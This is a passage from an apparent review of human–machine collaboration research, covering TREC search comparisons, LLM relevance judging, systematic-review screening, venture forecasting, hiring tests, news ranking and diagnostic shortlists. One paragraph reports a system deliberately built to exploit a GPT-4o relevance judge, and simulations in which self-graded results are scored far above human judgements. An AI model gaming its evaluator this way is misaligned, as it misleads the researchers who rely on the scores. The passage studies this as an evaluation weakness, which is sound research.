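In most of the pooled experiments, a person saw the machine's answer to each case and then decided. Searching a large archive is different because nobody can read every document, so either people or a program must choose which ones to read. Lawyers looking for evidence and medical researchers looking for studies to review both face this choice.

### Continuous active learning

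People who search by hand can miss far more than they think. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched for documents on 51 requests. They continued with each request until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found about 20%.

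In *continuous active learning*, a program chooses what people read and learns from their reactions. In the brake-part case, Cormack and Grossman's version would work like this:

1. The lawyer writes a short description of a relevant email. The program uses it as the first example of a relevant document.
2. The program picks 100 emails at random and labels them irrelevant for the time being. Relevant emails are usually rare, so nearly all of these labels are correct.
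3. From the two sets of examples, the program calculates how strongly each word points to relevance. It then scores every email that the lawyer hasn't read.
4. The lawyer reads the email with the highest score and marks it relevant or irrelevant.
5. The program adds her judgement to its examples, swaps the 100 random emails for a new set, and calculates the scores again. The lawyer then reads the new top emails. The batches start at one email and grow by a tenth each round, rounded up.
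6. The cycle repeats until she has found enough relevant emails.

For example, the lawyer might mark as relevant a few emails that contain the engineers' nickname for the part. The system then gives the nickname more weight and ranks other emails that use it higher, even if she never notices it.

The lawyer keeps defining the objective throughout the search, because with each email she decides whether it belongs on the correct list. But the program selects which email she reads next, so that choice is machine-only even if she reads thousands of emails. It would become a hybrid if she also ran her own keyword searches or picked the examples from which the program learns. Setting the objective and doing the work are hard to tell apart only when she makes a mistake. If she misreads an email, she misstates her own objective and also gives the program a bad example.

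Cormack and Grossman tried the method on 50 topics that a University of Waterloo team had searched by hand. The team had spent an average of 2.1 hours on each topic, writing queries and judging about 261 documents. On the vast majority of topics, the program found the same share of relevant documents with less reading. On a few topics with very few relevant documents, the team found some that the program missed. When the method failed, it tended to find almost nothing beyond its starting example, so a user would notice and could start again with a different example.

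### The 2016 Total Recall comparison

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC, where research teams test their search systems on the same documents and topics. In 2015 and 2016, its Total Recall track tested how quickly systems could find nearly all the relevant documents. The 2016 teams searched about 290,000 emails from Jeb Bush's years as governor of Florida for messages on 34 topics, including a bid to host the Olympics and a trademark dispute involving Bacardi.

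NIST's assessors had judged emails on each topic beforehand. Whenever a team submitted an email, a server returned the stored judgement, so every team had the same simulated reviewer. Automatic systems could use only the emails, the topic description and these judgements. Human-assisted teams could also run searches, read emails and do outside research.

*Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) compared the systems by *recall at R*. R is the number of relevant documents on a topic, and recall at R is the share of them that a system finds in its first R submissions. If a topic has 38 relevant emails, recall at R is the share of those emails among the system's first 38 submissions, and a perfect system would score 1.

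The track's baseline program, which used continuous active learning, averaged 0.71. The two human-assisted entries, from the commercial groups e-Discovery Team and Catalyst, averaged 0.67 and 0.51. The 95% confidence interval for the program's lead over the e-Discovery Team ran from −0.012 to 0.095, so chance could explain that lead, but not the much larger leads that both had over Catalyst.

The e-Discovery Team also had an advantage because it did not submit every email it read. The rules required teams to do so, as they read, so that all their reading would count as effort. On topic 434, the Bacardi dispute, the team read 83 emails but submitted only the 38 it considered relevant. The assessors agreed on 33 of these. R, the number of relevant emails, was also 38, so the team scored 33/38 = 0.87. But after 83 emails, the baseline program and Catalyst had each found 37 of the 38 relevant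 emails, or 0.97.

To correct for such reading, Grossman and colleagues scored the other systems at a later cut-off:

cut-off = R + H − h

H is the number of emails the team read beforehand, and h is how many of those it judged relevant and submitted. Subtracting h avoids counting the same emails twice. On topic 434, where h includes the five emails on which the assessors disagreed with the team, the cut-off is 38 + 83 − 38 = 83. Across all 34 topics, the correction raised the program's average to 0.79 and Catalyst's to 0.61, while the e-Discovery Team's stayed at 0.67. The program's new 12-point lead over the e-Discovery Team is unlikely to be due to chance.

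The result also depends on whose judgements count as correct. Three other NIST assessors independently judged a sample of 50 emails per topic. The e-Discovery Team disputed the official judgements and supplied its own.

| System | Official judgements | Official, corrected for reading | Majority of three other assessors, uncorrected | e-Discovery Team's judgements, corrected for reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
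| Baseline program | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| e-Discovery Team | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Catalyst | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

Judged by the majority vote of the other assessors, the e-Discovery Team scored slightly higher than the program, but the difference was not significant and the figures leave out the team's earlier reading. Counting that reading would probably make the two about equal, because the program reached 0.70 by the same vote after 100 more emails per topic.

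The last column should favour the e-Discovery Team because it uses the team's own judgements as the reference answers, yet the program still matched the team. The program had also been learning from the official judgements, which reflected a slightly different objective. When Grossman and colleagues let it learn from the team's judgements instead, its score rose to 0.79.

Recall at R measures an early stage of the search, but a lawyer who must hand over nearly all the relevant emails cares about the end. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, in *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview*, give the scores after a further 1,000 emails per topic. By the official judgements, the program scored 0.93, the e-Discovery Team 0.83 and Catalyst 0.79. By the majority vote, the program now led too, with 0.85 against 0.77 and 0.73.

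Each system also had to declare when it would stop. By that point, the program had found 95% of the relevant emails, and each human-assisted team had found about 74%. Part of this difference arose because the program's rule made it stop late. It continued until the number of irrelevant emails exceeded half the number of relevant ones by more than 1,000. Even on the Bacardi topic, which had 38 relevant emails, the reviewer would have read over 1,000 irrelevant ones, adding about 17 hours of reading at a minute each.

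The program also found more of the emails that NIST's assessors had marked as especially important. At R, it had found 78% of these and the e-Discovery Team 77%, a smaller gap than for relevant emails in general. After another 1,000 emails, the program led by 96% to 88%.

The official judgements may have favoured the program for another reason. The organisers had used machine learning, along with human searches, to choose which emails the assessors judged, and they counted all the others as irrelevant. The assessors had judged 88% of the program's first R emails but only 59% of Catalyst's. Cormack therefore reviewed a sample of Catalyst's emails blind. He considered 79% of the judged emails relevant but only 10% of the unjudged ones, so counting the unjudged emails as irrelevant probably hadn't lowered Catalyst's score much.

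Cormack had a role in this check, and he and Grossman had also built the baseline program, helped to run the track and co-written both analyses, so this evidence is not independent. Other entrants offer some independent evidence. According to the abstracts in NIST's *Proceedings* (2015), one team tried to improve the program in the track's first year, found it "extremely strong" and could not consistently beat it. But the e-Discovery Team claimed that its three lawyers had the best F1 score at their stopping point on all 30 topics that year. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, so a system scores lower if it keeps retrieving irrelevant emails. The lawyers also reported a clear win on the one topic that required legal analysis.

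Human-assisted entries had won earlier TREC tasks in which systems returned a ranked list for a new topic, and Grossman and colleagues had expected them to win this one. The result probably changed because each system received immediate feedback from the Total Recall server on whether every document it submitted was relevant. A person's ideas about where to look help most when a program has little other information. The test also can't isolate what people contributed, because the human-assisted teams used different software from the baseline.

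### Language models as relevance judges

NIST's assessors made nearly 62,000 judgements for the Total Recall track. Such work is slow and expensive, so search researchers have begun to ask whether language models could make the judgements instead, with or without human help.

Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, tested this at TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. The study covered only the search for passages. Nineteen teams submitted 77 sets of results for 301 queries taken from Bing. A tool called UMBRELA asked the language model GPT-4o to grade each passage from 0 (nothing to do with the query) to 3 (a clear answer). The researchers compared four ways of judging:

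| Method | What the NIST assessor did | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Judged every passage in the pool | 27 |
| Filtered | Judged only passages that the model graded above 0, without seeing the grades | 29 |
| Post-edited | Saw the model's grades for those passages and could change them | 30 |
| Automatic | Nothing | 301 |

The purpose of the judging was to rank the 77 entries, so the researchers measured how well the rankings agreed. They used *Kendall's tau*, which compares the order of every pair of entries:

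τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The automatic and manual rankings had a tau of 0.89 when the researchers scored each entry on its first 20 passages. The 77 entries form 2,926 pairs, and the two rankings ordered roughly 160 of them differently. The average tau on single topics was only 0.55, but many of these differences cancelled out over 27 topics.

The filtered and post-edited rankings agreed with the manual ranking no better than the automatic one did. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the extra human work brought no obvious benefit. The design weakens this conclusion because the assessors judged each topic by only one method. The filtered and post-edited rankings therefore came from different topics than the manual ranking, and differences between topics could have hidden a modest improvement. Also, no two assessors judged the same topics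 independently, so we don't know how closely a second person would have matched the first.

The study also couldn't have found synergy, because it used manual judgements as the reference answers, which gave the person alone a perfect score by definition. It could show only how much accuracy is lost when people do less of the judging. In the two hybrids, the model's filter cut the assessors' reading by about 40%, but the assessors never saw passages that the model graded 0, so any relevant ones among them were lost.

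In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) objected that the high overall agreement came largely from entries that were easy to tell apart. Among the 20 best entries by human judgement, tau fell to 0.51, so the two methods ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. Researchers need these close comparisons to show that a new system beats the best existing one. But with only 27 manually judged queries, some of the disagreement may be noise in the human ranking.

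Clarke's team had also entered a system in the track that was built to exploit an automatic judge. The system pooled the top 20 results from 15 ordinary searches, had GPT-4o judge them, and ranked them by those judgments. It came fifth by automatic judging and 28th by human judging.

Automatic judging can go wrong even when nobody intends to cheat, because a model that judges relevance well is also useful for searching. Clarke and Dietz simulated every team using UMBRELA's grades to reorder its results. By human judgement, the reordering consistently improved the searches. But when UMBRELA also scored the results that its own grades had ordered, twelve entries scored above 0.95 out of 1, while human judgements put them between 0.68 and 0.72. Tau fell to 0.63 among the top 60 entries and to −0.40 among the top five, where the two methods put seven of the ten pairs in opposite orders.

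A hybrid would suffer from the same bias if a language model supplied the reference answers, because the hybrid would lose points whenever the person corrected a mistake that the model also makes. Testers can use a model to screen out clearly weak systems cheaply, but they need human judgements to choose between systems of similar quality.

### Screening papers for systematic reviews

Researchers who write a systematic review try to find every study on a question. They search databases, screen the titles and abstracts, and then read the full text of the papers they kept. Keeping an ineligible paper adds some reading time, but rejecting an eligible one usually removes it from the review for good.

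A person and a language model can each screen every paper, and a fixed rule can combine their decisions. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* describes two such rules. Under the parallel rule, reviewers keep a paper if either the person or the model selects it, which finds more eligible papers but leaves more to read. Under the series rule, they keep it only if both select it, which leaves less to read but misses more eligible papers.

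*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) reports a preregistered test on 1,131 papers that might concern the social meaning of people's gaze. Figalová, who led the review, screened all of them. Four trained assistants split the papers among themselves, and several language models screened them too. The researchers later confirmed 316 papers as eligible. The pairs in the table work in parallel.

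| Screeners | Eligible papers kept (of 316) | Share of all papers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Review lead | 262 | 42% |
| Assistants | 260 | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 261 | 44% |
| Review lead and assistants | 310 | 57% |
| Review lead and GPT-5.4 | 307 | 57% |
| Assistants and GPT-5.4 | 296 | 57% |
| Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 | 295 | 73% |
| GPT-5.4, run twice | 276 | 48% |

Working alone, the review lead, the assistants and GPT-5.4 each missed about one eligible paper in six. Adding any second screener helped, so a fair test compares a person and a model with two models. Together, the assistants and GPT-5.4 found about as many eligible papers as the two models did, but left 172 fewer papers to read in full. The assistants spent 27 hours screening, so their help saves time overall only if checking a full text takes more than about nine and a half minutes.

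A review team that already plans to use two human screeners could instead replace the assistants with GPT-5.4. In this case, that would have saved those 27 hours, but it would have found three fewer eligible papers and left almost the same number of full texts to read.

The results for Figalová, the review lead, may be inflated because she alone also decided which full texts were eligible. Her interpretation of the criteria therefore shaped both her screening and the reference answers. Seven eligible papers were kept in only one of the study's nine screening results, and for six of them that result was hers. The assistants had no part in the final decisions, so their pairing with GPT-5.4 is more reliable evidence of what human help adds.

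All the figures in the table are probably somewhat too high. The researchers sought the full text of a paper only if the review lead, the assistants, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 had kept it, which left 209 papers unchecked. A later run of GPT-5.4 kept 13 of them, and the researchers decided two of those should have gone on to a full reading. Nobody knows how many eligible papers every screener missed.

GPT-5.4's results also varied with how the researchers used it. It kept 83% of the eligible papers when they gave it batches of about 100, but only 67% when they gave it all the papers in one file. Testing only the single file would have greatly overstated how much people add. Even with the same batches and instructions, two runs disagreed about 94 papers, 29 of them eligible.

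Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, tested older models on 23 medical reviews. On a sample of 800 papers, three human researchers found between 72% and 78% of the eligible ones, while GPT-4o found 91%. GPT-3.5, with instructions that strongly favoured keeping papers, found all of them. The team then tested many combinations of people and models, in parallel and in series. In the 66 combinations that found every eligible paper, at most 46% of the papers kept were eligible. GPT-3.5 alone had already reached 46%, so adding a person brought no gain by that measure.

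But GPT-3.5 found every eligible paper partly because it rejected so few papers. It kept 61% of the ineligible ones. This is a bigger problem in the full search, where only about one paper in 440 was eligible, than in the sample, where a third were. At the same rate, GPT-3.5 would keep about 72,000 ineligible papers from the 119,000 in the full search.

To save more human time, a model can screen first and pass on only the papers it keeps. People can then remove papers it wrongly kept but can't recover those it rejected. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) estimates that a model trained for one review would have spared people 86% of the ineligible papers and lost 9% of the eligible ones. Two models in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* missed more of the eligible papers, 20% and 32.5%, so the researchers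 had people resolve disagreements and uncertain cases. Even on the simpler task of recognising randomised trials, the five tools in *Artificial intelligence for the science of evidence synthesis* missed 6% to 13%.

Whether a 9% loss is acceptable depends on how many papers human screeners would miss. Each of the three people in Sanghera and colleagues' test missed more than 20% of the eligible papers, so a single screener might well do worse than the model. But reviews normally use at least two screeners, and in Figalová and colleagues' study the review lead and assistants together missed only 2% of the papers known to be eligible.

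## Ranking ventures, applicants, news and diagnoses

Researchers who screen papers want to keep every eligible one, but investors, employers and editors have money, vacancies or space for only some candidates and need to put the best first. Language models have ranked ventures better than investors and managers, and recruiters who often overruled a hiring test made worse hires. But news editors did better than an algorithm when it had little data about the reader.

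### Thirty ventures on Kickstarter

On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, people pledge money towards products that often don't exist yet. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested whether people or language models were better at predicting which projects would raise the most. They picked 30 American technology projects that were still raising money at the end of October 2025. All had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the results. The researchers posted every prediction online before anyone knew the outcomes.

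The language model GPT-5 condensed each project's page into about 500 words, leaving out the product's name and the money raised so far. Three groups then worked from these summaries:

- **Language models.** Each of 19 models compared every project with every other and named the one that would raise more. Thirty projects make 435 pairs, and each model judged every pair in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. The more comparisons a project won, the higher it ranked.
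- **Managers.** The researchers recruited 346 managers online and divided the same 870 comparisons among them, three to a person. Their choices produced a single pooled ranking.
- **Investors.** Three MBA students or recent graduates, with experience in fields such as venture capital and consulting, each ranked all 30 projects on paper while on camera.

The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the true order. The best investor scored 0.45 and the worst 0.04, while the managers' pooled ranking scored 0.19. With only 30 projects, chance could easily produce a correlation below about 0.31.

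The researchers then merged the rankings by putting the scores behind each one on a common scale and adding them with equal weight:

| Ranking | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and best investor | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini | 0.77 |
| Three best models | 0.69 |

The best model's ranking got worse when it was combined with the best investor's. The investor may still have known something useful, because equal weights give a weak forecaster as much influence as a strong one. The researchers tried four ways of merging and got similar results, but none was designed to give the better forecaster more weight.

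Gemini did better when paired with a second model instead of the investor, although the pair's gain of 0.03 over Gemini alone was not statistically significant. Of the 253 possible pairs of forecasters, only this one beat Gemini, so it may have done so by chance.

The same doubt applies to the individual winners, since the researchers identified the best model and the best investor only after they had the outcomes. A fund would have to choose a model or an investor beforehand, and might pick the investor who scored 0.04. The 19 models averaged 0.51, much closer to the best investor's score than Gemini's 0.74 is. Even with the winners chosen afterwards, the gap between Gemini and the best investor narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.063).

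Only the models ranked a second set of 26 projects. Gemini's correlation fell to about 0.63, and a version of GPT-5 overtook it with about 0.69. The second set was harder because more of its projects raised almost nothing. Gemini's correlation would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because the top scorer among 19 has usually had some luck.

The people's results changed much more when the researchers switched to top-five value, which is the money raised by the five projects a forecaster ranked highest, as a share of the money raised by the five most successful projects. The managers' ranking captured 85% and the best investor's only 50%, although the investor's correlation was more than twice as high. Csaszar and colleagues explain that the managers made most of their mistakes among mediocre projects, while the investor failed to rank the most valuable projects at the top.

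This measure depended heavily on very few projects. The true top five raised about $1.17 million, and two of them, a finger-worn computer controller ($482,000) and a modular vacuum cleaner ($429,000), raised 78% of that. A forecaster who put both in the top five was therefore sure to score at least 78%, while one who included only one of them could score at most about 66%. The investor, who scored 50%, must have included exactly one. Swapping in the other would have raised that score to over 80%.

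Top-five value is the right measure for a fund that can back five ventures, but because only two of the 30 were big successes, it is weak evidence of which forecaster would do better next time. Several of the models captured more than 83%, so the managers were about as good as the best machines on this measure, though one different choice could have changed that.

The summaries may also have put people at a disadvantage. Everyone had the same text, but Kickstarter's backers see photographs and videos too, and an experienced investor might learn more from a product demonstration than from 500 words. The amount a project raises is also only a rough guide to whether the business will succeed.

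Csaszar and colleagues warn that when a machine is much better than people, a person who makes the final decision can reintroduce errors. The tournament didn't test this directly, because nobody saw a model's ranking before making their own. The researchers calculated the hybrid afterwards using the investors' completed rankings, and they accept that people and models might do better if they worked together on the forecast.

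### Recruiters who overrule a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied what happened when recruiters at 15 firms ignored a machine's rating of job applicants. The jobs were low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. Applicants completed an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red based on which answers had predicted success in the job. Recruiters saw the rating before they decided, and could weigh it against the applicant's CV and interview however they chose.

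The researchers measured the quality of a hire mainly by how long the person stayed. The firms cared about this because the median worker left after 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training.

The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. Workers stayed about 25% longer when recruiters had the test scores, which is an example of augmentation. To find out whether recruiters also improved on the machine's advice, the researchers looked at cases where recruiters overruled it.

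They counted an *exception* for every pair of applicants in which the recruiter hired the one with the lower rating and left out the one with the higher rating. Some groups of applicants offer more chances to do this than others, so they divided by the largest number possible:

exception rate = exceptions made / most exceptions possible

Suppose four greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the recruiter hires one green and one yellow. She has made three exceptions, because she chose the yellow over three unhired greens. If she had hired both yellows, she would have chosen each over four greens and made eight exceptions, the most possible. Her exception rate is therefore 3/8, or 37.5%. In the real data, which covered 91,000 hires by 445 recruiters after testing began, the average rate was 22%.

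Hoffman and colleagues found that recruiters who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. They compared recruiters at the same location who had similar applicants. When one recruiter overruled the test at a rate one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher than another, the people she hired stayed about 6% less time. The test also helped less at locations where recruiters often overruled it. If recruiters had overruled the test only when they knew something it missed, those who did so more often should have made better hires. Many therefore seem to have overruled it because of bias or mistaken beliefs, even if they sometimes had good reasons.

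The researchers did not assign recruiters to overrule the test more or less often, so something else could explain the pattern. Most obviously, the best applicants may have turned the job down. The researchers could see who started work but not who received an offer, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had refused would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. But the result held in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where it is less likely that every green applicant refused.

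They could also check some individual decisions. Nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, but recruiters sometimes passed over an applicant and then hired the same person in a later month. Greens hired late like this stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, although this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. The evidence against hiring reds was stronger. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows about 12% longer.

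The researchers found no sign that recruiters who made more exceptions hired more productive people, which could have been a reason to accept shorter stays. They had the number of tasks completed per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and the data were precise enough to rule out a large benefit.

The study compares recruiters with one another and never tests a machine-only system. The colours alone couldn't have filled the jobs. An average group had about 260 applicants, of whom roughly 125 were green and 49 got jobs, so someone or something still had to choose among the greens. A fair machine-only comparison would need either a finer score or a random draw among the greens. The results support limiting how often recruiters can hire below the top colour, but they don't show whether a recruiter chooses among greens better than a random draw would.

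Hoffman and colleagues also caution that their result may not apply to every job. These recruiters generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to learn from their mistakes, and the work was simple enough for a questionnaire to predict. The researchers cite a study of scientific grant proposals in which reviewers' judgements contained useful information that applicants' CVs and other measurable facts did not.

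### Editors and an algorithm on a news site

A news editor can see within minutes whether readers click on a story, while a recruiter may not find out for months that a hire was bad. In *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021) compared editors with an algorithm in an experiment on the home page of a large German news site from December 2017 to May 2018.

Editors selected about 80 articles for the page and put them in order. On randomly chosen visits, the algorithm moved an article up to fourth place and left the first three alone. It chose an article on the topic it predicted would interest the reader most, based on that reader's earlier clicks and what other readers were clicking on at the time. On all other visits, everyone saw the same order, set by the editors.

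The fourth article drew about 2.7 clicks per 100 visits. Over all visits, the algorithm's choices drew 1.1% fewer clicks than the editors', or about three fewer per 10,000 visits. But when the researchers compared each person's visits only with that person's other visits, the algorithm's choices drew about 4% more clicks. One-time visitors don't affect the second comparison, and they are among the readers on whom the algorithm had the least data. The first figure includes them, so it is the better guide for a site that wants the algorithm to fill the position for everyone.

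The difference between the two figures comes from how much the algorithm knew about each reader:

| Reader's earlier visits | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Editors' choice drew more clicks |
| About 5 | Algorithm began to lead |
| 50 | Algorithm's choice drew about 18.5% more clicks |
| More than 50 | Little further improvement |

With a new reader, the algorithm could rely only on what was popular with other people, and editors were better at judging that. Editors also did better on days with surprising news, when past clicks were a poor guide to what people wanted to read. For one week, a programming error stopped the algorithm from receiving new data about individual readers, and it fell behind the editors again. Its performance dropped less for readers who already had a long history on the site. The algorithm also needed less information about people with typical tastes, and it matched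 the editors for them even with no personal data.

These results suggest a simple hybrid that shows the editors' choice to new readers and the algorithm's choice to regular ones. In the published version of the study, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculate from the experiment that the best combination of editors and algorithm could increase clicks by up to 13%, but they did not test the combination. A site could easily apply such a rule because it already knows how often a reader has visited when it chooses an article. The Kickstarter researchers had no comparable sign of when to trust an investor over a model.

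The algorithm could choose only from articles that editors had already put on the page, so the experiment didn't test a machine-only system. Editors had presumably screened out stories that would have attracted clicks but embarrassed the newspaper. A machine that chose from everything the newsroom produced might do better or worse.

The algorithm used a method that Google engineers published in 2010. It predicted interest in a topic, not in a particular article, and updated its predictions only once a day. A current system that reads the articles might serve new readers much better, which would reduce the editors' advantage.

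Clicks also don't measure everything a newspaper may want. The algorithm reduced the variety of topics each person read about, especially for people who had read narrowly before the experiment. Claussen and colleagues argue that the site's editors cared about clicks too, because advertising funded the site and the editors watched the click figures closely. But an editor who put an important story above a popular one would score lower in this comparison without having made a mistake.

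News organisations often use a more cautious hybrid, in which editors control the main parts of the page and an algorithm arranges the rest. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) notes that news organisations may also filter the algorithm's suggestions, for example to remove old stories, and that researchers know relatively little about how well such hybrids work.

### Merging ranked diagnoses

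A doctor unsure what is wrong with a patient may list several possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, and a language model can do the same. A fixed rule can then merge the two lists. Merging an investor's ranking with a model's made it worse, but merged diagnoses can be right even when both first choices are wrong.

Suppose a patient with a swollen knee has Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. A doctor and a model each list three diagnoses, and the rule gives a diagnosis three points for first place, two for second and one for third.

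| Diagnosis | Doctor | Model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyme disease | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Gout | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Injury | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bacterial infection | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The doctor wrongly ranks gout first, and the model wrongly ranks rheumatoid arthritis first. Because their mistakes differ and both rank the correct answer, Lyme disease, second, the merged list puts it first. If a second model with similar training replaced the doctor and gave the same list as the first model, rheumatoid arthritis would get six points and Lyme disease four, and the merged list would be wrong.

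The important factor here is the *error correlation*, the extent to which two parties tend to go wrong on the same cases. A doctor might think of gout because she has recently seen several patients with it, while a model might favour rheumatoid arthritis because medical texts discuss it at length. Neither reason affects the other party. But a misleading test result in the patient's file could lead both to the same wrong diagnosis, and merging their lists would then only make that diagnosis look more certain.

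Merging a person's answers with a model's is more promising when there are many possible answers. If the only question is whether a patient has Lyme disease, a doctor and a model that are both wrong must agree. If they can name any of thousands of conditions, they can make different mistakes, so agreement is better evidence that they are right. But if the doctor isn't accurate enough, merging in her list mostly adds points to wrong diagnoses.

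### Choosing from a shortlist

A machine can also rank *n* items and show the top *k* to a person, who chooses one. If *k* is 1, the machine decides alone, and if *k* is *n*, the person does. In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) analyse mathematically whether a value in between gives a better chance of picking the best item. In their main example, a doctor chooses a label for a patient's medical record.

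Suppose the machine ranks the right diagnosis first 60% of the time and in its top two 90% of the time. It shows the doctor its top two. When the right diagnosis is one of them, a skilled doctor picks it 80% of the time and a less skilled one 65%. Out of 100 patients:

| Where the machine ranks the right diagnosis | Patients | Skilled doctor gets right | Less skilled doctor gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
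| First | 60 | 48 | 39 |
| Second | 30 | 24 | 19.5 |
| Lower, so the doctor never sees it | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 58.5 |

With the skilled doctor, the hybrid correctly diagnoses 24 patients whom the machine alone would have misdiagnosed and misdiagnoses 12 whom the machine would have diagnosed correctly, so the number of correct diagnoses rises from 60 to 72. With the less skilled doctor, those figures are 19.5 and 21, so the hybrid does slightly worse than the machine alone.

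The break-even point is 60/90, or about 67%, which is how often a doctor would pick the right one of the two diagnoses by always accepting the machine's first choice. The doctor who is right 65% of the time therefore does better than a coin toss, but worse than always accepting the machine's first choice.

For synergy, the hybrid must also beat the doctor working alone. Choosing between two diagnoses is easier than choosing among ten, so a doctor who is right 80% of the time when the shortlist includes the right diagnosis might be right only 55% of the time without a shortlist. The hybrid's 72% would then beat both the doctor alone and the machine alone. But if she were right 75% of the time alone, the shortlist would lower her accuracy, because it omits the right diagnosis in ten cases out of 100.

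A longer list is more likely to include the right diagnosis but makes the choice harder. If a list of three included the right diagnosis 95% of the time, but the skilled doctor picked it from those lists only 74% of the time, the hybrid would be right about 70% of the time, and the list of two would be better.

To get general results, Donahue and colleagues need a description of how people and machines make mistakes. They mainly use the *Mallows model*, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of items it puts in the wrong order:

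P(ranking) = e^(−φ × pairs in the wrong order) / Z

A higher φ means greater accuracy, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The person and the machine each draw a ranking from this formula. In the basic version, their errors are independent.

Donahue and colleagues prove that if a person and a machine are equally accurate, having the person choose from the machine's top two items always gives a better chance of picking the best item than either has alone. The proof pairs each case in which the person corrects the machine's mistake with a case in which the person rejects the machine's correct first choice. Swapping the best item with the machine's wrong first choice in both rankings turns the first case into the second. With a shortlist of two, the swap removes one mistake from the machine's ranking but adds at least one to the person's. The second case is therefore never more likely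 than the first, and in some pairs it is less likely.

When the two differ in accuracy, it matters which of them is better. The formula gives these chances of picking the best of three items, with φ set at 1 for the less accurate party and 1.15 for the more accurate one:

| | Machine alone | Person alone | Person chooses from the machine's top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate | 66.5% | 66.5% | 69.3% |
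| Person more accurate | 66.5% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| Machine more accurate | 70.6% | 66.5% | 70.5% |

A person who is four points better than the machine still gains from its shortlist, but when the machine is four points better, the hybrid does no better than the machine alone. The machine only has to put the best item in the top two, which even the weaker machine does 91% of the time, so extra accuracy there adds little. The person makes the final choice, so each of their mistakes leaves the hybrid with a wrong answer. This result is awkward for the many organisations that add a person because their machine is accurate.

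The gains disappear if the machine's order influences the person too strongly. Suppose the doctor doesn't compare the two diagnoses but takes the machine's first choice 80% of the time and its second choice 20% of the time. She gets 48 of the first 60 patients right and 6 of the next 30, for a total of 54, fewer than the machine's 60. Donahue and colleagues call this influence *anchoring*. They prove that if a person treats the machine's ranking as the truth and departs from it only through random error, the hybrid always does worse than the machine, however skilled the person is. In their simulations with five items, weaker anchoring still allowed some gain, mostly with short lists.

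These results come from a mathematical model, and no doctors took part. If the model is right, a hospital should show the two diagnoses in random order, or ask the doctor for her own ranking first. The review of 52 clinical studies described earlier found larger gains when clinicians saw the machine's output from the start, but those gains were over clinicians working alone, not over the machine alone.

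## AI agents with and without human guidance

In the ranking and diagnosis experiments, the machine gave one answer to each case, and a mistake on one case didn't affect the next. An AI *agent* is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching the web, clicking buttons or running code. People give it a goal, and it makes a plan, takes a step and uses the result to choose the next one, sometimes for hundreds of steps.

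Errors can therefore build up. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result, it succeeds only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰ = 0.67). Misreading the goal is worse, because the agent can carry out every later step perfectly and still produce the wrong thing. Suppose the law firm in the brake-part case asks an agent for a timeline of failures, and the agent takes "failure" to mean an accident. It then leaves parts that cracked in testing out of its search, timeline and summary. A lawyer who reads the plan can fix this with one sentence. If she sees only the finished timeline, she may not notice the gap, and if she does, the agent has to start again.

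People can also step in midway, but by then the agent may have changed something in the outside world. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) covers this situation with a benchmark for web agents whose users interrupt them. An agent that has already ordered the wrong item has to cancel the order as well as change its plan.

### Three comparisons

Three projects have compared an agent working alone with the same agent working with a person or a program simulating one. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *CowPilot*, a browser extension in which an agent proposes each action and carries it out within five seconds unless the user objects. The user can take over at any point and then hand back control. They tested it on 27 web tasks, such as finding a post in an online forum.

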